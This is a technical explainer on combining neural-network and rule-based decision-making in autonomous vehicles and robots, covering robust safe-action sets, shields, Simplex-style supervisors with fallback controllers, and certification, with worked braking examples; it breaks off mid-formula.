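# Combining machine learning with rule-based decision-making in autonomous machines: robust actions and how to certify them

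## What is a hybrid of learned and rule-based decision-making, and why build one?

A hybrid of learned and rule-based decision-making is control software for an autonomous machine that combines a learned component with a rule-based one. The learned component, usually a neural network, gets its behaviour from training on data or experience. The rule-based component follows conditions, formulas or a physical model that people wrote. Engineers build hybrids for cars, aircraft, robots and power grids. They use the learned component to handle varied situations and the rules to keep the machine's actions within limits that people can state and check.

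Control theorists use "hybrid system" differently, to mean a system whose state changes partly smoothly and partly in jumps, such as a car whose speed varies continuously while its gearbox steps from one gear to the next. A machine that switches between a learned and a rule-based controller is usually hybrid in both senses.

### The loop, and one left turn

Cars, aircraft and power grids of this kind are cyber-physical systems, whose software senses a physical process and acts on it in a repeating loop. Sifakis and Harel (2022), in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, divide each pass through the loop into steps. When a car turns left across oncoming traffic without a green arrow, for example, perception converts camera and other sensor data into objects, such as a vehicle approaching in a certain lane. Reflection, the second step, updates a model of the surroundings and of what may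 happen next. Goal management picks the goals that fit the situation, and planning computes the steering, throttle and brake commands. The car's movement changes the scene, and the loop starts again perhaps a tenth of a second later, so a whole trip can take hundreds of thousands of passes.

The car controls only part of this. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, separates controllable actions, such as the car's own speed and steering, from uncontrollable ones, such as what the oncoming driver does. Sifakis also separates invariant goals, which must hold at every moment (no collision), from transient goals, which end once the machine reaches them (complete the turn). A car that waits at the junction forever meets the invariant goal but not the transient one.

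On 3 June 2022, a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had started to turn left in San Francisco when a vehicle came towards it at about 40 miles an hour, in a lane reserved for buses and right turns with a limit of 25. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), the software predicted that the vehicle would turn right, into the car's path, and a safety feature called the reflexive planner braked hard in the middle of the junction. Braking was reasonable given that prediction, but it was a bad response to what happened, because the vehicle went straight on and struck the car's right rear side. The crash injured two people, according to *GM startup Cruise recalls and revises self-driving software after crash* (Shepardson, 2022). The police put most of the blame on the other driver, and Cruise counted one such event in more than 123,560 driverless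 left turns of this type, but it still recalled the software in 80 vehicles.

### Specification, operational design domain, disturbance set

Any claim that a machine is safe depends on three things that people have to write down first. The specification is the precise statement of what the system must always or never do. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as certain speeds, weather, road types or a particular district of a city. The disturbance set contains all the errors and outside influences the designer assumes can occur, from sensor noise to the behaviour of other drivers.

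In symbols, let *x*ₖ be the state at pass *k* of the loop (positions and speeds, say), *u*ₖ the action the machine takes and *w*ₖ the disturbance. The next state is

*x*ₖ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₖ, *u*ₖ, *w*ₖ).

A simple specification requires the state *x*ₖ to stay inside an allowed set *S* for every *k*. A guarantee then means that the state stays in *S* while the machine is inside its operational design domain and every *w*ₖ lies in the disturbance set *W*. The guarantee does not apply outside those conditions.

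Whether a left turn is safe can depend on *W*, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the car needs four seconds to clear the oncoming lane. If the designer assumes that nobody approaches faster than 30 miles an hour (13.4 metres a second), a gap of 54 metres is enough, and a rule that requires 54 metres is correct relative to that assumption. A vehicle at 40 miles an hour covers 54 metres in three seconds and arrives a second too early. The designer can enlarge *W* to include faster vehicles, which makes the car wait longer for a gap, or can shrink the operational design domain. Cruise shrank the domain right after its crash by switching off unprotected left turns across the fleet and confining the cars to a smaller area. It then brought the turns back gradually with new software.

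### What each kind of component does well and badly

Rules are attractive because people can read them. Harel and Marron (2021), in *Creating a Foundation for Next-Generation Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a rule that a car must brake when it senses a stationary obstacle and has less than a second left to stop. An engineer can turn that rule into working code in several ways, and a second engineer can check the code against the rule. It is unclear how to put the same requirement into a network that learned to avoid collisions from good and bad examples, or where to look for it afterwards. Complete rule-based planners can be nearly as compact as a single rule. The Intelligent Driver Model, which *SAH-Drive* (2025) treats as typical, calculates a car's acceleration from its speed, the distance to the vehicle ahead and a few preset parameters.

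Rule-based decision-making becomes harder to design as the number of cases grows. Sifakis and Harel cite a catalogue of 176 types of hazard for autonomous vehicles, in nine categories. Traditional safety engineering gives each hazard its own mechanism for detection, isolation and recovery, and the hazards also combine. Many road situations are hard to list. Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019), in *Autonomics*, mention cyclists who weave between road and pavement, police officers who direct traffic by hand, and a passenger who urgently wants to get out where there is no safe place to stop. Rules that are each correct can also fail together. If four cars reach a four-way stop at the same time and strictly obey the right-of-way rule, they will wait for one another indefinitely.

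Learned components are useful for tasks where nobody can write the rules. Neural networks can recognise pedestrians, for example, even though no one has a usable formula for what a pedestrian looks like in camera pixels. But they can also make mistakes that no human would. Sifakis and Harel recall an autopilot that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light, whereas a human driver would know that traffic lights aren't in the sky. Nobody can work out a network's behaviour from its millions of parameters, or divide it into parts with known jobs, as engineers do with ordinary software to find a fault or see what a change will affect. In planning, *RAD-LAD* (2026) describes a similar trade-off. Planners that imitate human driving may generalise, but they often break safety constraints in closed-loop tests, where the car's own actions change what happens next. A well-known rule-based planner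 does well on standard benchmarks, but its fixed structure limits it in rare situations.

### The argument for joining them

Harel, Marron and Sifakis argue, roughly, that a complete set of rules is out of reach because future autonomous systems will meet conditions that nobody foresaw when building them. Many of these systems are also critical, and under standards such as ISO 26262, which covers electronics in cars, developers are expected to show at design time how the system will behave. Learned components do not allow that. The remaining option, in their view, is to divide the work between rules and learning, and to trade some performance for trustworthiness where it matters. For example, a learned component can read traffic signs, while a rule keeps the car below a known speed limit. A model-based method suits lane keeping on a clean, well-marked motorway, while learning probably suits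 a road covered in sand.

Harel and colleagues acknowledged that something has to judge whether the road is clean or sandy, and that this judgement must also be assigned to either a learned or a rule-based component. They offered hybrid design as a direction for research, not a worked-out method. They also thought that most of the hard problems, such as specifying what the system should do, would remain even if either approach could work alone.

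Sifakis has since written that safety-critical systems need failure rates of around 10⁻⁸ per hour, which AI components alone cannot currently guarantee. At an average of 25 miles an hour, that is one failure in 2.5 billion miles. Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, reports driving 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026, less than a tenth of that distance. Driving alone therefore cannot yet show that a car meets the target. The rest of the evidence has to come from reasoning about how the system works, and written rules give that reasoning explicit statements to work from. This seems the best reason for hybrid design, and it applies even if the learned components drive well.

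### The argument for a single network

The opposing camp, which includes Tesla, Wayve and Waabi, trains one end-to-end network to turn raw sensor data into driving commands. In a post reproduced in *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI software, gives as his first reason that "codifying human values is incredibly difficult" and that learning them from data is easier. His example, recounted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, is a car that must either drive through a puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane. Human drivers make this choice without thinking, but it is hard to imagine a set of rules that would cover every such case.

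Another reason to use a single network is that engineers who fix in advance what perception passes to planning may leave out what matters, such as signs that an animal beside the road is about to cross. In a single network, the training signal runs from the driving commands back to the sensor inputs, so every stage adjusts to the final result. Futu's fuller list of Elluswamy's reasons also includes predictable computing time and easier scaling to rare cases. Fortune (2025) gives a similar rationale for Wayve's approach, saying that rules might not account for the complexity of real roads.

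There is good evidence that learned driving improves with more data and computing power. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) found that as both grow, driving in closed-loop simulation improves along with the training loss. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) lists several studies with similar results, including one that found roughly log-linear gains in end-to-end driving. Splitting a system into modules does not by itself make it safe. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) tested end-to-end autopilots in critical situations in a simulator and found that their overall failure rates were comparable to those of four modular ones.

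Given the curves, Sifakis goes too far in calling the reliance on scale a "technically unfounded gamble". But growth is log-linear, so each further gain of equal size needs several times more data than the last. The curves also mostly track average performance, while a target of 10⁻⁸ per hour concerns very rare events. The case for scale therefore depends on whether the improvement extends to rare cases and whether anyone could demonstrate that it does.

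Waymo's position falls between the camps. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the company's early design, with one module for pedestrians and another for traffic lights, as "modular spaghetti" that nobody could maintain at scale. Waymo moved to fewer, larger networks but kept a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. This check is possible because the main model outputs explicit objects and road elements as well as internal numbers that only a network can use, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). The checking layer is itself partly AI, so the learned and rule-based parts are less separate than the word "hybrid" suggests.

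In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a Waymo vice president said that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Axios pointed out that the standards Waymo recommends also favour Waymo, and considered the debate open. Waymo reports 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas. That is a strong record for the whole system, but no comparable fleet drives without the checking layer, so we can't tell from this figure how much the layer contributes.

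### Two controlled comparisons

Simulation allows a direct comparison of learned and hand-written planners that road driving does not. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) tested sixteen hand-written planners in place of the learned one in UniAD, an end-to-end driving model, and left its learned perception unchanged. Nine scored higher than the learned planner and seven lower. The best scored 41.8 out of 100, compared with 32.0 for the learned planner. When a stationary car was in the way, UniAD's planner hit it in 31 of 80 scenarios and the best hand-written planner in 13. When other cars deliberately steered at the vehicle, the rules brought no improvement. A newer learned model, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios, so the result reflects the weakness of UniAD's planner more than the limits of learning.

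*Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) combines a learned planner with a rule-based one, using a common check and a scoring formula to choose between their plans at each step. On a benchmark of unusual, highly interactive scenes, the combination scored 54.1, against 44.1 for the better of its two planners. In a separate comparison, at-fault collisions fell from 25 with either planner alone to 16 with the combination. Part of that reduction must come from a stricter check and emergency braking about twice as hard, which an engineer could also have added to a single planner.

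### Where the rules can sit

Mosaic uses its rules mainly to select. Engineers have found four main places for rules around a learned component:

- A supervisor can watch the learned component and hand control to a simple, trusted fallback controller when danger approaches, as in the long-established Simplex design.
- A shield can limit the available actions to a safe action set, often at the last point before the motors and brakes, where *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) places such filters.
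- A selector can compare plans from several planners, discard those that fail a check and pick the best of the rest.
- A correction step can repair a trained network's known errors, so that its output matches the specification on the inputs where it used to fail.

### Verification and certification

Wherever the rules sit, verifying the finished machine is different from certifying it. Verification means checking whether the system meets its specification, while certification means that an authority has accepted the evidence. A developer can verify a system against a poor specification, and the evidence an authority accepts, such as test results and records of the development process, can fall well short of proof.

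For hybrids, Sifakis and Harel propose what they call relative verification, which means proving that the rule-based parts are correct while assuming that the learned parts are. For the left turn, this could be a proof that the car never enters a gap that is too short, provided that the perception system measures the oncoming vehicle's speed to within a stated error. This condition would have to be stated as a probability, since no one can guarantee that a network is always right. They think formal verification can do no better for a hybrid.

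Harel and Marron note that some public authorities let the makers of autonomous vehicles certify their own products because they lack standards and ways to assess compliance, although the public might expect otherwise.

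## What makes an action robust and not merely optimal?

A planner that picks the best-scoring action has to assume something about how the world will respond. If that assumption is wrong, the action may turn out badly, and its score doesn't show how badly. A robust action stays acceptable under every response in the disturbance set, even if another action would score better under the most likely response.

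*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) illustrates the difference with a simulated car whose steering sometimes reverses, so that a command to turn right sends it left. When the car is near an obstacle, a command to turn right avoids the obstacle if the steering works but causes a collision if it reverses. Driving straight is robust because reversing a steering command of zero changes nothing.

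In symbols, an ordinary planner picks the action *u* that minimises a cost *J*(*f*(*x*, *u*, *ŵ*)) for one assumed disturbance *ŵ*. Robust optimisation picks the *u* that minimises the largest cost over the whole disturbance set *W*:

min over *u* of [ max over *w* in *W* of *J*(*f*(*x*, *u*, *w*)) ].

This produces the single action with the least bad worst case. Safety usually requires less, and any action will do if the machine can still meet its specification afterwards, whatever happens.

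### Safe states and safe actions

Checking only the next moment can miss a failure that is already unavoidable. A car doing 20 metres a second, ten metres from a wall, has not hit anything yet, but no action can prevent a crash. Its state is still in the allowed set *S* but not in the safe set *C*, which contains only the states from which some controller can keep the system inside *S* for ever, whatever disturbances in *W* occur.

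For a state *x* and an action *u*, the one-step reachable set contains every state that could come next:

*R*(*x*, *u*) = { *f*(*x*, *u*, *w*) : *w* in *W* }.

Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, use this set to say which actions a shield should let through. If *U* contains all the actions the machine can physically perform, the safe action set is

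*U*safe(*x*) = { *u* in *U* : *R*(*x*, *u*) lies inside *C* }.

Its members are the robust actions. The definition helps only if every state in *C* has at least one robust action, so that the machine never runs out of them. This property is called robust control invariance. Trodden, Maestre and Ishii (2025), in *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances*, take the definition from the control theorist Bertsekas. A system can have many invariant sets, but the largest one contains all the others, as *Characterization, Verification and Computation of Robust Controlled Invariants for Monotone Dynamical Systems* (2023) notes. Algorithms look for this largest set by repeatedly discarding states from which no action guarantees that the system stays in the remaining set.

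A system that starts in *C* and takes only robust actions stays safe for ever. The proof takes three lines:

1. The starting state *x*₀ is in *C*.
2. If *x*ₖ is in *C*, a robust action *u*ₖ exists, and taking it puts *x*ₖ₊₁ in *R*(*x*ₖ, *u*ₖ), hence in *C*, whichever *w*ₖ in *W* occurs.
3. By induction every *x*ₖ is in *C*, and *C* lies inside *S*, so the system never breaks its specification.

*Interval-driven discrete-time general nonlinear robust control* (2020) uses the same induction for any controller that stays within a set of permitted pairs of state and action. The proof holds however the controller chooses among them, which makes it useful for hybrids, where a neural network that nobody can explain may make the choice. The proof does depend on *f*, *W* and the measured state being correct.

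In the definition above, the controller chooses an action before it knows the disturbance, so that action has to work for every disturbance. *Automaton-based Implicit Controlled Invariant Set Computation for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2021) contrasts this with the case where the controller can measure the disturbance before it acts. This case is easier because the controller needs only some suitable action for each disturbance. For example, if a car can measure the road's grip before it decides, a better sensor can enlarge the safe set without any change to the brakes.

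### A car, an obstacle and uncertain brakes

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres a second with a stationary obstacle 50 metres ahead. It makes one decision per second and prefers the fastest progress. Let *u* be the acceleration it holds for the next second (negative if it brakes) and *b* the deceleration its brakes can deliver. After that second the car has covered 20 + *u*/2 metres and its speed is 20 + *u*. It is still safe if the remaining distance is at least its stopping distance, which is speed squared divided by 2*b*. Stolz and colleagues use the same condition for a simulated vehicle among obstacles. Here it reads

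50 − (20 + *u*/2) ≥ (20 + *u*)² / (2*b*).

If the brakes deliver 8 m/s², the inequality simplifies to *u*² + 48*u* − 80 ≤ 0, and the car may accelerate at up to about 1.6 m/s². A planner that assumes this braking rate and maximises progress will choose that upper limit. One second later, the car is travelling at 21.6 m/s with 29.2 metres left, and it needs almost exactly that distance to stop.

Now suppose the brakes may deliver only 5 m/s², perhaps because the road is wet. The inequality becomes *u*² + 45*u* + 100 ≤ 0, and the car must already brake at about 2.4 m/s². If it instead accelerated at 1.6 m/s², the previously optimal action, it would need about 47 metres to stop and would hit the obstacle at about 13 metres a second, or 30 miles an hour.

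If the distance sensor may also read 3 metres too high, the designer has to replace 50 with 47. This gives *u*² + 45*u* + 130 ≤ 0, and the car must brake at about 3.1 m/s².

The safe set in this example is invariant. Suppose the car brakes as hard as the weakest brakes allow. In one second, the distance to the obstacle shrinks by *v* − *b*/2, where *v* is the speed at the start of that second, and the stopping distance shrinks by the same amount. (If the car stops within the second, it stops before the obstacle.) A car that could stop in time at the start of the second can therefore still do so at the end, so full braking is a robust action in every safe state.

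### Why a set is more useful than one action

If full braking is always robust, a rule that always commanded it would keep the car safe but make it useless. When the brakes can deliver at least 5 m/s², the safe action set contains every deceleration from 2.4 m/s² up to full braking, and the learned component can choose within that range for comfort or for the sake of the traffic behind.

*Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) shows why the set of allowed actions should be as large as possible. For a safety specification that some controller can meet, there is exactly one most permissive controller, which allows every action that any safe controller would allow. A shield built on it overrides the learned component only when some disturbance could otherwise push the system out of the set of safe states. A shield that allowed fewer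 actions would be just as safe but would interfere more often.

Sets also let a designer combine specifications. If a lorry close behind makes braking harder than 4 m/s² unsafe, the car can intersect the two sets and brake at between 2.4 and 4 m/s². Corsi and colleagues do this for robots that discover obstacles as they move. They warn that an action can satisfy both specifications now and still lead to a state where the two sets have no action in common. The designer has to remove such actions too, then any actions that lead to states where the removal has left no options, and repeat this until there are no more actions to remove.

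When the safe action set is empty, perhaps because it is too late to act, the designer can no longer guarantee safety. Failure is still not certain, since the worst disturbance may not occur. In the braking example, if the brakes may deliver only 4 m/s², the stopping distance is exactly 50 metres and full braking is the only robust action. If the brakes may deliver even less, no action is robust.

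An empty set can also mean that the disturbance set is too large for the machine to have any safe state. Trodden and colleagues derive formulas for when this happens in linear systems. For example, if a deviation grows by a quarter at each step when left alone, and the controller can push it back by at most 1 unit per step, their formula gives a disturbance limit of 1/1.25, or 0.8 units per step. If disturbances can exceed that limit, no safe set exists, however wide the allowed range. The designer then has to use a stronger actuator or narrow the operational design domain.

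The calculation may also be too coarse. In *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, Reed and Lahijanian (2024) built a shield for a simulated Earth-observing satellite from a learned model with six inputs. When they asked for actions that keep the satellite safe for all time, the algorithm found none, which they attributed to what the simplified model leaves out. They then asked only for safety over the next two one-minute steps, with a violation probability below 5%. This worked for 59.6% of the model's states, but in 20.4% no action qualified. They also simulated 1,000 satellites that chose their actions at random for ten orbits. All of them survived with the shield, and all of them failed without it. This is much better than the two-step guarantee ensures, which is encouraging, but it is evidence from a simulator and not a proof.

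It helps to know when the set of safe actions is close to empty. *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (Fikri, 2026) computes this set for certain machines as an exact interval, along with a reserve that measures how much room is left. In a test with 16 combinations of extreme model errors, the system stayed safe throughout, but the reserve fell to 0.007 newton-metres, under 1% of the motor's maximum torque.

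### The price of robustness

Widening the disturbance set can remove robust actions but never add them, so the best remaining action is at most as good as before. In the braking example, the car covers 20.8 metres in the next second if it plans for full-strength brakes, 18.8 if it allows for weak brakes, and about 18.4 if it also allows for an error in the range. The last two distances are about 10% and 11% shorter than the first.

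Operations researchers call this loss the price of robustness. *Robust Procurement Planning for Community Choice Aggregators* (2026), a study of local bodies that buy electricity for their residents, defines it as

PoR(Γ) = ( *Z*(Γ) − *Z*(0) ) / *Z*(0),

where *Z* is the total cost of the best plan and Γ is the uncertainty budget, which sets how much can go wrong at once. The idea of a budget comes from Bertsimas and Sim, who proposed it in 2004. As *Optimistic Robust Optimization With Applications To Machine Learning* (2017) explains, it lets the designer trade robustness against performance by limiting how many quantities may deviate from their expected values together. The car has two such quantities, its brakes and its range sensor. With a budget of zero it may accelerate at 1.6 m/s². With a budget of one it must brake at 2.4, because weak brakes are the worse of the two faults (a range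 error alone would still allow it to accelerate at about 0.65). With a budget of two it must brake at 3.1. Most of the price in this case comes from the brakes, so better knowledge of the road surface would be worth more than a better range sensor.

The price of robustness does not always rise steadily. In the electricity study, the explicit charge for adverse market prices rose with the budget at first, then fell as the budget grew further, because the more cautious plans relied less on the market.

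A disturbance set that is too wide can also make good actions look unsafe. Seo and Bajcsy studied a car that learns from images through a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. If the disturbance set includes physically impossible predictions, even driving straight looks unsafe. In a variant where the car drifts sideways and forwards, they compared two ways of planning for bad outcomes. Taking the worst of ten sampled predictions marked 16.2% of the safe states as unsafe. A disturbance set calibrated on recorded data marked only 2.3% and also led to fewer failures, 2.1% against 3.4%. Ignoring disturbances led to failure in 21.8% of runs. On a real robot arm, the calibrated set cut failures from 44% to 13%. Some of the apparent drawbacks of robustness therefore come from a badly chosen disturbance set.

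### Worst case, probability or reward

Everything so far has used the worst-case definition. Researchers also call actions and policies robust in two weaker senses. (A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation.)

| Definition | Requirement | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | every *x*ₖ in *S*, for every sequence of disturbances in *W* | no violation, ever, while disturbances stay in *W* |
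| Chance constraint | P(*x*₀, …, *x*ₙ all in *S*) ≥ *α* | a violation within *n* steps has probability at most 1 − *α* |
| Worst-case reward | maximise, over policies, the lowest expected reward over a set of models | a floor under the average reward, for every model in the set |

The three definitions can give different results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fast merge earns 10 points if it succeeds and −100 if it ends in a collision, which happens with a probability between 1% and 2%. A slow merge earns 5 points and never ends in a collision. Only the slow merge is robust under the worst-case definition, while a chance constraint of 95% permits both. The fast merge has the higher worst-case average reward, since it averages 7.8 points even at a 2% collision probability, compared with 5 for the slow merge.

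Worst-case guarantees require disturbances with a known limit. Many noise models, including the bell curve, have no such limit. Reed and Lahijanian point out that under such noise the probability of staying in a bounded region forever is zero, because a large enough shock eventually arrives. The errors of a perception network are also hard to bound.

The strength of a chance constraint depends greatly on whether its probability covers one step or the whole mission. Engineers often convert between the two with Boole's inequality, by which the probability of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the probabilities at each step. To meet a target of 10⁻⁸ per hour this way, a car that decides once a second can allow a failure probability of only about 3 × 10⁻¹² per decision. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works from per-step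 risk to total risk, and derives a bound that grows in proportion to time. With a 5% limit on each short stretch of driving, such a bound reaches 100% after twenty stretches and then provides no guarantee.

According to *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026), the conversion covers a plan carried out as first made, but the true risk of a controller that replans at every step is difficult to assess. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (2021) gives an example with two bends and a total crash risk of at most 10%. The first plan is to take the first bend fast, which uses the whole 10%, and the second slowly. If the car survives the first bend, the planner replans with a new 10% limit and speeds up for the second bend as well. The total risk can then reach 19%, although each plan stayed within the limit.

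Optimisers also tend to take as much risk as they are allowed. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two actions, one that costs nothing but always fails and one that costs 1 and succeeds half the time. If the required success rate is 25%, the lowest-cost policy is to choose between them by coin toss, which means choosing certain failure half the time. The paper removes this incentive by counting only the cost of successful runs. For a simulated delivery robot with a required success rate of 60%, this lowered the average cost of successful deliveries from 21.8 to 19.7. Under the ordinary policy, the robot had sometimes abandoned a delivery to save energy.

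The worst-case-reward definition comes from the theory of robust Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process describes a task by its states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. In the robust version, those probabilities are known only to lie in some set. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows that for sets of arbitrary shape, even finding the worst case of one fixed policy can be computationally intractable (NP-hard). Researchers therefore often assume that an imaginary adversary chooses the worst probabilities separately for each state and action, which *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) calls (*s*, *a*)-rectangularity. A looser version lets the adversary choose separately for each state but not for each action.

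Assuming that each state can go wrong separately makes the problem tractable but can be too pessimistic, since real errors often share a cause. In one experiment in *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018), the worst-case return of an ordinary policy was 35.63 when errors in different states were linked and 31.51 when they were separate. Optimising against separate errors raised the 31.51 to 38.69, though it may have lowered performance under other models in the set.

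A higher guaranteed minimum for the average reward still does not limit how often the machine crashes. The crash rate depends on the penalty the designer assigns to a crash. In the merging example, raising the penalty from 100 points to 1,000 makes the slow merge the better choice, but the theory provides no way to determine the right penalty.

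## How does a rule-based supervisor take over from a learned controller?

In the braking example, full braking is a robust action in every safe state. A controller that only brakes can therefore prevent a crash after a bad decision by the car's learned component, as long as it takes over while the car can still stop in time. The Simplex architecture applies this idea to control systems in general.

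Simplex is older than the current interest in neural networks. It grew out of work on factory software that had to be dependable and easy to change, described in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995). In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) used it to upgrade control software while the system was running, with the example of a machine that deposits thin films on semiconductor wafers. An upgrade that might contain bugs poses much the same problem as a neural network that nobody can verify, because both need something simpler ready to take over.

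### The parts of a Simplex system

A Simplex system has a performance controller (here the learned component), a fallback controller and a supervisor with a switching rule. In its general form, each pass through the control loop goes as follows:

1. Both controllers read the state and compute an action.
2. The supervisor predicts the state that the learned component's action would lead to.
3. If the fallback could still recover from that state, the learned component's action goes to the motors. If not, the fallback takes control.
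4. While the fallback is in control, the supervisor checks at each pass whether the system has recovered enough to hand control back.

Lui Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* explains the principle with two sorting programs, a fast one that nobody can verify and a slow one that has been verified. The fast program may rearrange the list but not add, change or delete items, and a short, verified check tests whether its output is in order. If the output is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the result is always correct and usually fast.

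A controller's command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is correct. Sha argues that the supervisor doesn't need to determine this, and can allow a questionable command if the fallback could recover from the result. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the fallback also doesn't need to do the same job as the learned controller. A robotaxi's fallback, for example, could stop the car without being able to finish the trip.

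Why not build several sophisticated controllers and let them vote? Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's 2001 paper of that name, gives a simple model of software reliability:

*R* = e^(−*kCt*/*E*),

where *C* is the program's complexity, *E* the effort spent on developing it, *t* the running time and *k* a constant. Suppose that one team's full effort gives a reliability of 0.9. If the team splits into three groups that each write their own version, each version has a reliability of only 0.9³, or 0.73. A majority vote among them reaches 0.82, which is worse than the single program, even if their faults are independent. A program with a tenth of the complexity would reach 0.97 on the same third of the effort. The model is crude, but it shows why a fallback should be simple.

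The Boeing 777 uses a similar arrangement, with a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. According to Sha, the aircraft should always fly within the range of states that the secondary controller can stabilise. ASTM has since published a standard for runtime assurance in aircraft.

### Why the supervisor must switch early

Since a crash can become unavoidable while the car is still in the allowed set, the supervisor has to switch to the fallback controller at the edge of a smaller set, which Foo calls the recovery region. This region contains the states from which that fallback can return the system to its target without leaving the allowed set. It lies inside the safe set, which also includes states from which only a better controller could recover.

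Engineers often find a recovery region with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling while the fallback is in control, much like the energy of a ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl. A common choice is

*V*(*x*) = *x*ᵀ*Px*,

where *x* lists the deviations from the target state and *P* is a matrix of weights. The states with *V*(*x*) ≤ 1 form an ellipsoid, and a system that starts inside it stays inside as long as the fallback is in control. Engineers look for the largest such ellipsoid that fits within the allowed set. The real recovery region usually extends further, so the supervisor will sometimes intervene when it didn't need to.

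The supervisor also has to check the state that the action will lead to, not just the current state. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres a second, its brakes can slow it at 5 m/s², and the supervisor checks once a second. The stopping distance is 40 metres, so at 41 metres from an obstacle the car is still in the recovery region. But if it holds its speed, it will be 21 metres away at the next check, and even with full braking from there it will hit the obstacle at about 14 metres a second.

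Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, measured how far ahead a supervisor needs to look. Their delivery robot had to stay within one metre of its path, and they deliberately injected faults into its main controller. In an idealised simulation, looking one control period (0.05 seconds) ahead was sufficient. The largest deviation in 4,000 runs was 0.98 metres. On the real robot, the same look-ahead failed badly. These are the totals for circular tracks of three curvatures, with two different fallbacks used separately and together:

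| Look-ahead | Interventions | Violations of the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

The proof behind the recovery region was sound for the model, but the model omitted wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits. Jäger and colleagues compensated for these omissions with a longer look-ahead, whose length they had to find by trial and error. They would prefer to include the missing effects in the model and prove what length is needed.

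They also tested the supervisor with a neural network that had learned to drive from a human operator. With a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path in three runs on an urban track. Away from the start and end of the track, the supervisor intervened about once per run, for roughly a second each time.

### Handing control back

If the supervisor returned control as soon as the system re-entered the recovery region, the learned component might push it straight out again. With a control period of 0.05 seconds, control could switch up to twenty times a second. This rapid switching, called chattering, makes the motion jerky and wears out motors and brakes.

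The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means using a stricter condition for handing control back than for taking it away. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, switch to the fallback when *V*(*x*) reaches 1 and back to the network only when *V*(*x*) has fallen below 0.1. Because *V* is quadratic, the deviations have to shrink to about a third of their size at the boundary.

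A separate hysteresis setting is not always necessary. Jäger and colleagues' supervisor already takes control from the learned controller at the edge of a large region and returns it inside a smaller ellipsoid. Tightening the return condition further in simulation, to 90% or 80% of the ellipsoid's threshold, made no systematic difference.

Rapid switching can also make a system unstable even if each controller would be stable alone, because each may reduce its own measure of deviation while increasing the other's. Control theorists rule this out by finding one measure that decreases under both controllers, or by requiring each controller to run for a minimum time before switching. For an unverified network, there is usually no such measure. The supervisor can still keep the system inside the recovery region, but it can't guarantee that the system will settle.

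Some designs blend the two controllers' actions instead of switching abruptly, giving the fallback more weight as danger approaches. This is smoother but harder to prove safe, since two reasonable actions can cancel out. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, averaging the two steers the machine straight into it.

### A car that learns to turn left

In an early example for road vehicles, *A Safety-Critical Decision Making and Control Framework*, Aksjonov and Kyrki (2022) simulated a car turning left across the path of one oncoming car, which has priority and never gives way. The learned component, a neural network with three layers of 128 units, uses the positions and speeds of both cars to set the throttle. One conventional controller steers, and another, the fallback, applies the brakes.

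The switching rule concerns the conflict point, where the two paths cross. For each car, the supervisor computes the time to reach it,

TTR = *d* / *v*,

where *d* is the car's distance from the point along its path and *v* its speed. If the turning car is 14 metres away at 7 metres a second and the oncoming car is 40 metres away at 10 metres a second, the times are two and four seconds. When the difference exceeds a threshold, the turning car may go first. Otherwise the supervisor calculates the braking distance,

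*d*safe = (*v*f² − *v*i²) / (2*a*),

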